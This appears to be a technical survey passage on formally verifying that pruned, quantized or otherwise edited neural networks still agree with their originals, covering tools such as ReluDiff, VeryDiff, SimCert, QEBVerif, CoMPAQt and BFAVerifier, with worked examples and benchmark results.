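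Zhang and colleagues ran BDD4BNN and NPAQ on the same 120 robustness queries. BDD4BNN answered all of them exactly, and NPAQ answered 115. By their reported averages, BDD4BNN was 5 to 1,340 times as fast. Only 89 of NPAQ's 115 estimates (77%) were within the permitted error, slightly below the guaranteed 80%, but a gap that small could easily be chance.

Newer counters have narrowed the gap in speed. Yang and colleagues built one on their solver CryptoMiniSat-BNN. It produced estimates with checked certificates for 827 of 960 queries within 5,000 seconds each, while the previous certified counter produced them for 41. Diagrams have another advantage when an engineer compares many edited versions with the same original, because the original's diagrams can stay in memory and only those of each edited version have to be built.

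### Agreement on a share of a real-valued region

A region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points, so the equivalent of a count is the share of the region's volume on which two networks agree. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, March 2026) proposed ε-γ similarity, which requires the networks' outputs to differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the region. γ is not the probability that the result is correct, although the paper calls it a confidence level.

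SimCert first finds two linear functions of the input that enclose the difference between the networks, using the layer-by-layer bounds from differential verification. To handle pruning, it replaces deleted neurons with zeros so that the layers still match. It then treats the input as random and computes upper bounds on the probability that the upper function exceeds ε and the probability that the lower one falls below −ε. Subtracting both bounds from 1 gives the minimum share of the region on which the networks agree to within ε.

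An earlier tool for single networks, PROVEN, bounds such probabilities with Hoeffding's inequality. Let t be the distance from a function's average to the limit, and let R be the width of the function's range. For one input, the probability of passing the limit is at most

exp(−2t²/R²)

This ignores how often the function gets close to the ends of its range. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance σ² and the largest distance M between the function and its average:

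exp(−t²/(2σ² + 2Mt/3))

Li and colleagues expect this to work better for compressed networks because the difference between the two outputs usually varies little. Their example has one input x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.5. The upper function is 0.03x + 0.40 and the lower one is 0.09x − 0.45. The table includes the exact values for comparison.

| Method | Upper function above 0.5 | Lower function below −0.5 | Guaranteed share |
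|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | At most 0.004 | At most 0.857 | 0.139 |
| Bernstein | At most 0.021 | At most 0.743 | 0.236 |
| Exact | 0 | 0.222 | 0.778 |

Bernstein's inequality gives a worse bound for the upper function, but its improvement on the lower function is larger. Both inequalities lose most of what the linear functions already guarantee, since the upper function never exceeds 0.43 and the lower function stays above −0.5 for 7/9 of the input values. The exact share is easy to calculate with one input variable but harder with many, which is where the inequalities are useful.

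Li and colleagues measured the largest radius around a test input for which they could guarantee a given share. On an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, where 15 pixels could vary, switching from Hoeffding's inequality to Bernstein's raised the radius from 0.021 to 0.032 for a share of 99.99%. On 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, Bernstein's inequality also gave narrower ranges for the share, especially when ε was small.

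They then pruned a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons and let 30 pixels vary. The worst-case radius in the table requires the two networks to agree within ε on the whole region, while the other two radii require this on 99.99% of it.

| Pruned | ε | Worst case | Hoeffding | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
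| 10% | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.120 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Allowing exceptions on 0.01% of the region increased the radius by 9% to 20%. The rows are not directly comparable because the more heavily pruned networks also had a larger ε, which is probably why the radius rises again at 15%.

### Rare inputs and attackers

These methods normally give every input in the region the same weight, so their results are a poor guide to how the networks behave on inputs that someone chooses on purpose. If two safety filters disagree on 0.01% of a region with 79 million inputs, an attacker has 7,900 inputs to exploit and needs only one, which they can search for systematically instead of guessing at random.

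In a region with many dimensions, two networks can agree on a high share of the inputs and still differ on the most relevant ones. When 30 pixels vary, the box with half the radius contains less than a billionth of the region's volume. Two networks could therefore agree on 99.99% of the region and still disagree on every image in that inner box, including the images most like the test image. The definition of ε-γ similarity allows this, although the worst-case radii rule it out for the CIFAR-10 networks above.

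Proponents of counting reply that a check for a single counterexample is often too strict to be informative. Baluta and colleagues argue that developers usually claim only that a system works with high probability, and that ordinary statistical error can be expected to produce some adversarial examples. Li and colleagues give the example of two compressed networks that both fail a worst-case check, although one deviates on 0.5% of inputs and the other on 10%. They consider it wasteful to reject an efficient network over a negligible probability of failure. Zhang and colleagues add that safety standards for autonomous vehicles specify failure rates, which a yes-or-no check cannot measure.

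The inputs also need not be weighted equally. Baluta and colleagues say their method could be extended to weighted counts, but they left this to future work. A decision diagram needs only a small change to handle weights if the input bits are independent. Each node takes a weighted average of its successors' shares. If x₃ is 1 on only 1% of inputs in the running example, and x₁ and x₂ are each 1 half the time, the neurons disagree on 0.5% of inputs instead of 25%. Realistic weights are much harder to specify for images, because neighboring pixels are not independent.

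Weighting the inputs is a convincing answer for failures that happen by chance, such as sensor noise, if the weights roughly match how often inputs occur in use. It does not address attackers, because no choice of weights describes someone who searches for inputs on which the networks differ. An exact count of zero rules out such an attack within the region counted, because it proves that the two networks agree on every input there.

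## Bounding the difference between real-valued networks

Most networks that engineers prune or retrain have real-valued weights, which computers store as floating-point numbers. An exact circuit for such a network would have to reproduce every rounding step, so verifiers treat the weights and inputs as real numbers and compute bounds on the outputs.

Most of this work concerns networks that use the ReLU activation function, which returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise.

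### Joining two networks into one

The simplest approach is to build a product network that subtracts one network's output from the other's, the real-valued counterpart of an ε-miter. An ordinary verifier for single networks can then check that the difference stays between −ε and ε.

The bounds from such a verifier are often too loose to be useful. Suppose the original network computes ReLU(x), the edited one computes ReLU(0.9x), and x lies between 0 and 1. The original's output then lies in [0, 1] and the edited network's in [0, 0.9]. Subtracting these intervals puts the difference in [−0.9, 1], because it pairs the smallest value of each with the largest value of the other. But both networks receive the same x, so the difference is 0.1x, which lies in [0, 0.1], and the interval from subtraction is 19 times as wide as it needs to be.

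A verifier can avoid this mistake by storing its bounds as formulas in x instead of numbers. This works as long as each neuron stays on or stays off throughout the region. But if x ranges from −1 to 1, no linear formula equals ReLU(x) everywhere, so the verifier encloses it between the lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. It encloses ReLU(0.9x) between 0.45x and 0.45x + 0.45. Subtracting the enclosures gives [−0.5, 0.55], although the true difference still lies in [0, 0.1]. Later layers can amplify the error.

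*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) tests verifiers on a product network made from two identical copies of a network, so the difference between their outputs is 0. ReluVal, a leading verifier, ran out of time after several hours. DeepPoly, another leading verifier, could not prove that the difference is 0 because it does not refine its first estimate. The ReluDiff tool, which tracks the difference directly, proved it in less than a second.

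### Tracking the difference through a layer

Differential verification bounds the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons, layer by layer, in addition to bounding the neurons themselves. Let x be the original network's values after some layer and y the edited network's values after the same layer. If W₁ and W₂ are the two networks' weights in the next layer, the difference there is W₁x − W₂y. Adding and subtracting W₁y gives

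W₁x − W₂y = W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y

The first term is the difference from earlier layers, multiplied by the original network's weights. The second term is the difference that the edit introduces in this layer. If the biases also differ, the program adds b₁ − b₂. At the input, x and y are equal, so the difference starts at 0. For two identical networks, the second term is always 0, so the difference stays 0 through to the output.

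Paulsen and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. The edit rounds every weight to the nearest whole number. The input x₁ lies between 4 and 6, and x₂ lies between 1 and 5. Before its ReLU, the first neuron computes 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ in the original network and 2x₁ − 2x₂ in the edited one. Bounding these two values separately puts their difference between −12.9 and 11.3. The update formula gives the difference as −0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, which lies between −1.1 and −0.5.

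For the whole example network, separate intervals bound the output difference to a range 48.7 wide. The product network narrows the range to 40.5, and tracking the difference narrows it to 7.3.

The method must pair every neuron with one in the other network, so both networks must have the same number of layers. Differences in layer width are easier to handle because the program can pad the narrower layer with zeros, as SimCert does for pruned neurons.

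### Passing the difference through ReLU

After applying the weights, the program calculates how ReLU changes the difference. In each network, a neuron may be on throughout the region, off throughout it, or on in only part of it, so a neuron and its counterpart in the other network have nine possible combinations. In the table, x and y are the ReLU inputs in the original and edited networks, respectively.

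| Original neuron | Edited neuron | Difference after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 |
| On | Off | x |
| Off | On | −y |
| On | On | x − y |
| Varies | Off | ReLU(x) |
| Off | Varies | −ReLU(y) |
| Varies | On | (x − y) + ReLU(−x) |
| On | Varies | (x − y) − ReLU(−y) |
| Varies | Varies | Between 0 and x − y |

The first four results are exact. The next two reuse the enclosure the program already computed for the single neuron, and the last three need a new one.

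The last row matters most for the comparison with product networks. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them farther apart, so the difference after ReLU lies between 0 and the difference before it. A small difference therefore stays small even when the bounds on each neuron's value are loose. For ReLU(x) and ReLU(0.9x) with x between −1 and 1, the difference before ReLU is 0.1x, so the difference afterwards lies in [−0.1, 0.1], compared with [−0.5, 0.55] from the product network.

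ReluDiff often replaces its formulas with plain numbers when a neuron varies, so the bounds on later layers no longer reflect how that neuron depends on the input. VeryDiff (Teuber et al., 2025) keeps more of this dependence by using zonotopes. A zonotope represents each value as a center plus multiples of shared variables that each range from −1 to 1. In the rounding example, the inputs become x₁ = 5 + s₁ and x₂ = 3 + 2s₂. The original network's first neuron is then 3.2 + 1.9s₁ − 4.2s₂, and the difference between the two networks' first neurons is −0.8 − 0.1s₁ − 0.2s₂.

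The program finds the range of such an expression by adding up the absolute values of its multipliers. For the difference, they add up to 0.3, so the difference lies within 0.3 of −0.8, between −1.1 and −0.5 as before. Multiplying by weights is exact for zonotopes, but a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative must be approximated, which adds a new term to cover the error. VeryDiff carries three zonotopes through the layers, one for each network and a "differential zonotope" for their difference. All three share the terms that describe the input.

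### Splitting the input region

If the bounds are too loose to prove the claim, the program splits the region and checks each part separately. In the small example with x between −1 and 1, one split at 0 is enough. On the negative half both neurons are off and the difference is 0, and on the positive half both are on and the difference is 0.1x. Together the halves give the exact range, [0, 0.1].

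With several inputs, the program has to choose which one to split. ReluVal picks the input with the most influence on the output, but that may be one that both networks respond to almost identically. Paulsen and colleagues instead estimate how differently the two networks respond to each input and multiply this by the width of the input's range. In their example, x₁ has a range of width 1.5 and x₂ a range of width 1. ReluVal's rule gives x₁ a score of 1.65 and x₂ a score of 0.5, so it would split x₁. But the networks' sensitivities to x₁ differ by only 0.1, while their sensitivities to x₂ may differ by as much as 1. The new rule gives x₁ a score of 0.15 and x₂ a score of 1, so ReluDiff splits x₂.

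VeryDiff's rule also accounts for the indirect effects of splitting an input. Besides narrowing the output range directly, a split can settle whether a neuron is on or off, which removes an approximation. After each failed check, VeryDiff looks for a counterexample by running both real networks on the center of the current part and on the points where its bounds suggest the largest violation.

Tighter bounds mean fewer splits. On one property of 42 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, ReluVal had to verify more than 66 million parts and took more than six hours, while ReluDiff had to verify about 66,000 and finished in under a minute.

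Splitting works best on networks with few inputs. Halving every input range once gives 32 parts for the collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, but 2⁷⁸⁴ parts for a 784-pixel image. VeryDiff is sound if its arithmetic is exact, meaning that it never certifies a false claim. It is not guaranteed to be complete, so it may never reach an answer on some true claims.

### ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and the exact encodings

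ReluDiff was the first tool for differential verification of neural networks. Paulsen and colleagues tested it on 49 networks trained for collision avoidance, MNIST digit recognition, or recognizing human activities from smartphone sensors. The edit shortened each weight from 32 bits to 16. With a limit of 30 minutes per claim, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 claims, ReluVal proved 413, and DeepPoly proved fewer than ReluVal.

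The input region strongly affected how many claims ReluDiff proved on the largest MNIST network, which has four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. When three pixels could take any value and the rest were fixed, ReluDiff proved all 100 claims. When every pixel could change by up to three of the 256 gray levels, it proved 22. ReluVal and DeepPoly proved none of those.

A second tool, NeuroDiff, followed later in 2020 with finer approximations. Teuber and colleagues report that it outperformed ReluDiff, but that its program checks a weaker claim than ε-equivalence. It bounds the change in one chosen output, usually the score of the predicted class, instead of in every output.

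Other researchers avoided approximation by encoding both networks exactly. MILPEquiv, also from 2020, uses mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. A standard way to encode a ReLU with input x and output z gives each neuron that varies a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If x lies between l and u, four inequalities are enough:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ x,  z ≤ ua,  z ≤ x − l(1 − a)

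Setting a to 1 forces z to equal x, and setting it to 0 forces z to be 0. The solver then looks for the largest difference in output over all inputs and all settings of these variables. This gives an exact answer if the solver finishes, but each additional neuron that varies can double the number of combinations.

NNEquiv (2021) instead enumerates paths by moving the set of possible inputs through the networks and splitting it in two wherever a neuron can be either on or off. Within each final piece, every neuron has a fixed state, so both networks are linear and easy to compare. Eleftheriadis and colleagues used SMT solvers, which treat "on or off" as a logical choice and combine a SAT-style search with linear arithmetic.

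None of these three encodings uses the similarity between the networks' weights, so a neuron that the edit left almost unchanged takes as much effort to analyze as one that it changed completely.

### How VeryDiff compares with other tools

Teuber and colleagues tested ε-equivalence on two sets of pruned networks. The first came from 45 ACAS collision-avoidance networks with 5% to 30% of their neurons removed, and used ε = 0.05. The second came from an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, 5% of them removed, and used ε = 1. For MNIST, either every pixel could change by three to six gray levels, or 15 to 24 chosen pixels could take any value. The ACAS set had 306 claims and the MNIST set had 701.

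The evaluation compared VeryDiff with MILPEquiv, NNEquiv and two general verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Marabou. The general verifiers received product networks as input. In the 2024 competition for neural network verifiers, α,β-CROWN was the fastest tool and Marabou was the fastest that used only a CPU. Each tool had two minutes per claim.

| Tool | ACAS: certified | ACAS: counterexamples | MNIST: certified | MNIST: counterexamples |
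|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | Not run in full | Not run in full |

VeryDiff settled all but three of the ACAS claims. On MNIST it certified twice as many claims as α,β-CROWN but left 287 undecided, and α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN found more because it first searches for adversarial examples, which VeryDiff does not do. An engineer could therefore run an attack first to catch bad edits quickly, then use VeryDiff on the edits that pass.

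On ACAS claims that both tools proved or refuted with a counterexample, VeryDiff was typically about 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN. The comparison puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, because Teuber and colleagues ran every tool on a single CPU thread and α,β-CROWN is designed to use a graphics processor. The speed ratios on MNIST may also be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time there tightening the bounds of individual neurons.

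In a separate test of NeuroDiff's weaker claim, VeryDiff certified 169 ACAS claims and NeuroDiff certified 121. On MNIST, VeryDiff certified 457 and NeuroDiff certified 410. VeryDiff also found many more counterexamples in both sets.

To measure how much of this comes from tracking the difference, Teuber and colleagues switched off the tracking and subtracted the two networks' zonotopes instead. The table also covers top-1 and δ-top-1 equivalence and includes networks that classify particle jets or grains of rice.

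| Networks | Relation | Certified with tracking | Certified without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS, pruned | ε | 150 | 149 |
| MNIST, pruned | ε | 352 | 23 |
| MNIST, pruned and retrained | ε | 484 | 106 |
| MNIST, pruned | Top-1 | 885 | 895 |
| MNIST, pruned and retrained | Top-1 | 1,401 | 1,433 |
| Particle jets, pruned and retrained | δ-top-1 | 77 | 73 |
| Rice, pruned | δ-top-1 | 236 | 200 |
| Rice, pruned and retrained | δ-top-1 | 347 | 339 |

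Tracking is essential for ε-equivalence on MNIST but made almost no difference on ACAS, where the networks have only five inputs and splitting alone can make the bounds tight. VeryDiff's lead over the other tools on ACAS must therefore come from something else, such as its zonotopes or its rule for choosing splits.

The results on the retrained MNIST networks are encouraging because retraining changes nearly every weight slightly, which leaves almost nothing for SAT sweeping to match. Differential verification only needs the weights to be close, though its advantage shrinks as they move apart. On the rice networks, tracking typically made VeryDiff more than 100 times as fast when the total difference in weights was below 20, but helped much less when it was above 100. Tracking also helped less in networks with four hidden layers than in those with two, partly because approximation errors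 build up from layer to layer.

Habeeb and Prabhakar argued in 2024 that product networks were more practical than earlier work suggested. VeryDiff's results are good evidence against this for networks with similar weights. The evidence is weaker for distilled networks, where W₁ − W₂ may be as large as the weights.

### Why tracking helps with δ-top-1 but not top-1

Tracking slightly reduced the number of top-1 proofs, and Teuber and colleagues argue that this is a limit of differential verification with any kind of bounds. Suppose the original network gives its winning class a lead of m over some other class, and tracking proves that the edit can reduce this lead by at most c. The edited network's lead is then at least m − c. Top-1 equivalence covers every input in the region, including those where the original's top two classes are almost tied and m is close to 0. For any positive c, m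 − c is negative at some of these inputs, so the bound cannot rule out a change of label there. The time spent computing it would have been better spent on more splits.

Requiring a minimum confidence δ removes near-ties, because the winning class must then lead every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), the gap introduced with δ-top-1 equivalence. For δ = 0.9, this gap is about 2.197. If the edit changes each score by less than half the gap, about 1.099, the winning class keeps its lead. For example, scores of 3.0 and 0.8 might become 2.0 and 1.8 without changing the label. A nonzero bound on the change in each score is therefore useful if it is below half the gap.

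Teuber and colleagues also give the lowest confidence that the gap condition allows for n classes as δ/(δ(2 − n) + n − 1). The table uses this formula with n = 5, the number of classes in the particle-jet networks.

| δ | Gap between scores | Safe change in each score | Lowest confidence admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | Less than 1.099 | 0.692 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | Less than 2.298 | 0.961 |
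| 0.999 | 6.907 | Less than 3.453 | 0.996 |

At δ = 0.5, the gap disappears and the check is the same as the one for top-1 equivalence. With two classes, as for rice, the condition is exact at every threshold.

VeryDiff solves a linear program for each ordered pair of classes rather than simply comparing the largest change with half the gap. A linear program finds the maximum of a linear formula subject to linear inequalities. Here, it finds the largest lead that the second class could have over the first in the edited network, given that the first class leads all others by the required gap in the original. The differential zonotope links the two networks' scores. If none of the maximums is positive, the networks are δ-top-1 equivalent on that part of the region. Five classes require 20 programs, and ten require 90.

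### The particle-jet networks

Teuber and colleagues tested δ-top-1 equivalence on networks for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The collider produces too much data to store, so fast hardware has to decide which events to keep. A network that classifies jets of particles could help, but it has to be very small. Each original network had 16 inputs and between 40 and 160 hidden neurons. Each edited network had 10% to 50% of these neurons removed and was then briefly retrained.

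The 40 edited networks, five sizes of input region and eight confidence thresholds gave 1,600 claims. The regions were boxes that extended between 0.1 and three standard deviations on the normalized inputs, so most were much larger than a small ball around a data point. With ten minutes per claim, VeryDiff found real counterexamples for 1,427 claims and certified 77. α,β-CROWN certified 18. On claims that both certified, VeryDiff was typically about 325 times as fast.

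The high number of counterexamples is expected, because heavy pruning had damaged many of the networks, and a counterexample is the correct result for such edits. Removing half of the smallest network's neurons, for example, cut its accuracy from 75% to 37%.

Tracking the difference accounts for only a small part of the lead over α,β-CROWN, since VeryDiff certified 73 claims without it. But tracking mattered for some of the more useful thresholds. In one case with δ = 0.9, VeryDiff found a proof in five minutes. Without tracking, it ran out of time after ten minutes, after making four times as many splits and covering only 19% of the input space. On claims that VeryDiff could prove with or without tracking, tracking made it up to 677 times as fast at δ = 0.99.

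Tracking helps less as δ approaches 1, because fewer inputs remain and the proof is easy even without it. The benefit should also vanish near 0.5, where the claim becomes top-1 equivalence. Teuber and colleagues suspect that tracking helps most somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9.

A lower δ gives a stronger guarantee. α,β-CROWN certified some threshold for ten of the networks, and VeryDiff certified an equal or lower one for each. For three of the ten, neither tool certified a threshold below 0.9999999. If the original network never reaches that confidence in the region, the guarantee is true but covers no inputs. An engineer should therefore also check how many realistic inputs exceed the threshold.

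The method can also be used for other edits. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) mentions a 2025 project in which researchers replaced networks' activation functions with polynomials and used VeryDiff on the resulting networks. Such networks can work directly on encrypted data, but they only approximate the originals.

### Comparing two runs of one network

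Two tools from 2026 apply the same idea to global robustness, which concerns two slightly different inputs to a single network. Their techniques may also work for comparing an original network with an edited one, though neither tool does this.

When one network runs on two inputs, W₁ and W₂ are equal, so the second term of the update formula vanishes. The difference comes from the inputs and passes through the layers. Athavale and colleagues found that the zonotopes for the two inputs must be constructed carefully. The program wrongly treats the inputs as equal if their zonotopes share all their terms, and loses the information that they are close if the zonotopes share none.

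TwoSafe represents the two inputs with one shared term and a small separate term for each. For inputs between 0 and 1 that may differ by at most 0.1, the first is 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05a and the second is 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05b, where s, a and b each range from −1 to 1. The difference is 0.05(a − b), which never exceeds 0.1 in size. The tool splits the ranges of these terms rather than the input range, because cutting the input range at a fixed point would miss pairs with one input on each side. The resulting parts overlap slightly.

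No useful classifier can give every pair of nearby inputs the same label, since two inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. An earlier definition therefore requires the label to stay the same only if the network is confident about the first input. Athavale and colleagues add a weaker version that applies only if the network is confident about both inputs. The weaker version suits systems that send uncertain cases to a person.

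TwoSafe verified a network with 561 inputs and 500 hidden neurons in seconds, for inputs that differed by up to 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. The previous tool had only reached 15 neurons, but the larger network's training included a penalty on large weights, which is known to make verification easier. A collision-avoidance network with 300 hidden neurons took almost two hours even for the weaker version at the lowest confidence threshold, 0.6. TwoSafe found no input to that network that reached the threshold, so the guarantee may not apply to any inputs.

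*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SABRE, which splits on whether the difference between two corresponding neurons is positive or negative, rather than on whether a single neuron is on or off, as many verifiers do. If both corresponding neurons vary, the difference after ReLU lies between 0 and the difference before it. When the sign of the difference before ReLU is unknown, the possible values form two triangles, and linear bounds that enclose both also include extra space. Once the sign is known, only one triangle remains, and linear bounds describe it exactly.

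In a small example, splitting on one neuron bounds the difference in output between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on the difference between two neurons raises the lower bound to −0.067. Fukuda and colleagues report that, across 817 problems, SABRE solved more and was faster than tools that split on individual neurons. SABRE is still incomplete, because the sign of a difference does not determine whether either neuron is on.

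An equivalence checker could use the same kind of split, since VeryDiff already computes a difference for every pair of neurons. This might help most with images, where VeryDiff has hundreds of inputs to choose from and halving the range of a single pixel achieves little.

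## Checking quantized, pruned, distilled and edited networks

Differential verification works best when each neuron in the edited network has a close counterpart in the original. Quantization keeps every neuron and changes nearly every weight slightly. Pruning removes some neurons, and distillation leaves no counterparts to compare. A targeted weight edit may change only one layer, but it is meant to change some outputs, so the equivalence claim has to allow for those changes.

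### Bounding the error from quantization

ReluDiff compared networks whose weights had fewer bits but whose neurons still passed floating-point values to one another. Many chips round those values too, so that they can compute mostly with integers. A proof that covers only rounded weights would not cover this extra rounding, which can change the output further. In a small example from *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022), rounding only the weights changes the network's output by at most 0.044 over the input region, while also rounding the values between layers raises that maximum to 0.067.

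Their tool, also called QEBVerif, extends the update formula for differential verification. Let x and W be the original's values and weights, and x̃ and W̃ the quantized ones. If hidden values have F bits after the binary point, the difference before the activation function is

W̃(x̃ − x) + (W̃ − W)x + (b̃ − b) ± 2^(−F−1)

The last term accounts for rounding to the nearest step, which moves a value by at most half a step. The activation function also differs, because a quantized neuron's output has an upper limit as well as a lower limit of 0. Each pair of neurons therefore has 18 possible combinations of states instead of nine.

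The paper's worked example has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Quantization rounds hidden weights such as 1.2 and −0.7 to 1.25 and −0.75. The inputs are whole numbers, one from 6 to 12 and the other from 3 to 9. The original network divides them by 15 and the quantized network divides them by 16, so the scaled inputs differ slightly. For the first hidden neuron, the difference between the networks lies between −0.194 and 0.133, mostly because of the rounding term, which is 0.125 in each direction. The formula gives a range of −0.245 to 0.118 for the difference at the output.

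This region contains only 49 inputs, and running them all gives the true range, −0.152 to 0.002. The computed range is valid but more than twice as wide, so it can't be used to prove the claim for ε = 0.2, even though the claim is true. QEBVerif then encodes both networks exactly in a mixed-integer program, which settles the claim if the solver has enough time. It also gives the solver the difference bounds for the hidden neurons as extra constraints.

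Zhang and colleagues tested the bounds on MNIST networks, using 30 images and five values of ε from 1 to 8 for each network. Every pixel could change by up to three gray levels. The table shows how many of each network's 150 claims the bounds proved without the solver. Some of the other claims may be false.

| Hidden layers | Separate bounds, 8 bits | QEBVerif, 4 bits | QEBVerif, 6 bits | QEBVerif, 8 bits |
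|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 64 | 88 | 130 | 136 |
| 2 × 100 | 0 | 49 | 88 | 108 |
| 3 × 100 | 0 | 1 | 70 | 86 |
| 2 × 512 | 1 | 35 | 102 | 128 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 27 |

Extra layers hurt more than extra width because each layer adds its own rounding error and multiplies earlier errors. The effect was so strong on a collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers and 4-bit values that QEBVerif's more precise variant proved none of 25 claims, while separate bounds proved 15. Adding the exact solver raised the share of claims resolved within an hour from 60% to 89% on one collision-avoidance network and the four smaller MNIST networks.

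For classifiers, Zhang and colleagues, like NeuroDiff, check a weaker claim that covers only the predicted class's score. The label could still change if another class's score rises above that one.

### Restoring agreement with the original classifier

Rounding nearly always changes the label of some input, so top-1 equivalence over the whole input domain is usually false. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, work out when the quantized network's answer is still safe to use. For each class, their tool, CoMPAQt, computes d, the largest lead with which the quantized network can choose that class while the original chooses a different one. If the quantized network's lead is greater than d, the original must choose the same class.

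This is close to δ-top-1 equivalence, but the condition is on the edited network's confidence instead of the original's. A device can therefore check the condition while running only the edited network.

The device stores the original network and several quantized versions, for example with 8, 12 and 16 bits. Suppose the values of d for the predicted class are 10, 5 and 1 for these versions. If the 8-bit version classifies an input with a lead of 2, that is below 10 and too small for a guarantee. It is also below 5, so the device skips the 12-bit version and tries the 16-bit one. If the lead there is above 1, the device returns the answer. Otherwise it runs the original. Either way, it returns the label the original would give. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report 100% consistency for this combined system, not for the 8-bit network alone.

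d is hard to compute because the search covers every possible input. An exact encoding of an 8-bit neuron needs eight yes-or-no variables for the rounding and two more for the limits at either end. CoMPAQt drops the first eight by letting the rounded value lie anywhere within half a step of the unrounded one. It also adds constraints that keep each quantized neuron within a computed distance of its counterpart. On a small network that predicts credit defaults, these constraints alone reduced the average value of d at 16 bits from 5.54 to 0.23.

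The table compares the share of test inputs that the guarantee covers with the share on which the 8-bit network agrees with the original. Each "2 × 50" network has two hidden layers of 50 neurons.

| Network | Covered, 8 bits | Agrees, 8 bits | Covered, 12 bits | Covered, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction, 2 × 50 | 64.1% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| Credit default, 2 × 50 | 80.8% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
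| MNIST, 2 × 50 | 14.0% | 98.7% | 91.0% | 99.4% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 15.0% | 99.0% | 94.9% | 99.6% |

The gap is widest on MNIST. The value of d must cover the worst disagreement on any possible image, and the vast majority of those look like noise, so it is too strict for most real digits. The device therefore sends most digits on to a more precise version. For the 2 × 50 MNIST network, starting with 12 bits is more efficient than starting with 8, because the 8-bit pass is usually wasted.

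Across the tests, the corrected system needed an average of 3.8 times less computing effort than the original. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen estimate this effort from the square of the number of bits in each multiplication, rather than measuring time or energy. The saving requires enough storage for every version.

A simulation of aircraft collision avoidance suggests that the correction is worth the overhead. Every second, a network chose whether and how sharply the aircraft should turn, and each turn changed the network's next input. Over 10,000 simulated encounters, the aircraft's path with the 8-bit networks differed from the original path by an average of 72,104 feet, or almost 14 miles. Even the 16-bit networks were off by 4,669 feet, while the corrected system followed the original path exactly.

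Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also tried a system that uses fewer resources and never runs the original network. If the 8-bit network's lead is too small, the device runs another 8-bit network, quantized from a separately trained model. In a test on credit defaults with four 8-bit networks, this version reached 99.97% consistency. Its guarantee is weaker than it looks, because a sufficiently confident answer from the second network matches the separately trained model, which may disagree with the original.

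### A single flipped bit

The smallest edit to a stored network is one flipped bit. An attacker can cause one with Rowhammer, which accesses rows of a memory chip so often that charge leaks and alters a bit in a neighboring row. Flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight changes 85 to −43. Floating-point networks are more fragile, since flipping one exponent bit can turn 0.078125 into a number above 10³⁷.

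A network with a million 8-bit parameters has eight million possible single-bit flips, each of which gives a different edited network. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool, BFAVerifier, that checks a weight's possible flips together instead of one by one. For example, the 4-bit weight −1 is stored as 1111, and a single flip can turn it into 7, −5, −3 or −2. BFAVerifier replaces the weight with two intervals that together contain all these values, one for the positive values and one for the negative. It then bounds the network's outputs for each interval. If the bounds are too loose, it halves the interval and tries again, and it can pass any remaining cases to an exact solver.

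The tests covered MNIST networks with up to five layers of 1,024 neurons and about six million parameters. For each network, Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 weights and up to 100 biases per layer. In the 8-bit networks, the bounds proved that 99.0% of the sampled parameters were safe against any single flip when the image stayed fixed. When each pixel could also change by up to four gray levels, the share was 96.2%. The 8-bit tests took about 15 hours in total on a graphics processor, compared with 488 hours for checking each flip separately.

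Before any bits were flipped, each network gave one label throughout every test region. If the flipped network gives the same label throughout a region, the two are top-1 equivalent there, although their scores may differ. A small percentage of undecided parameters can still leave a network vulnerable, because an attacker needs only one that works. If 1% of a million parameters remain undecided, the attacker has 10,000 possible targets. Zhang and colleagues propose using the list of undecided parameters to decide which parts of memory to protect. Their tests allowed up to four flipped bits, but only within a single parameter.

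### Lining up a pruned network with the original

A pruned connection is equivalent to a connection with a weight of 0. To represent a deleted neuron, the engineer puts it back with all its incoming weights and its bias set to 0. The neuron then outputs ReLU(0) = 0, so the padded network computes exactly the same function as the pruned one. The padded network also has the same shape as the original, so tools such as VeryDiff and SimCert can compare the two layer by layer.

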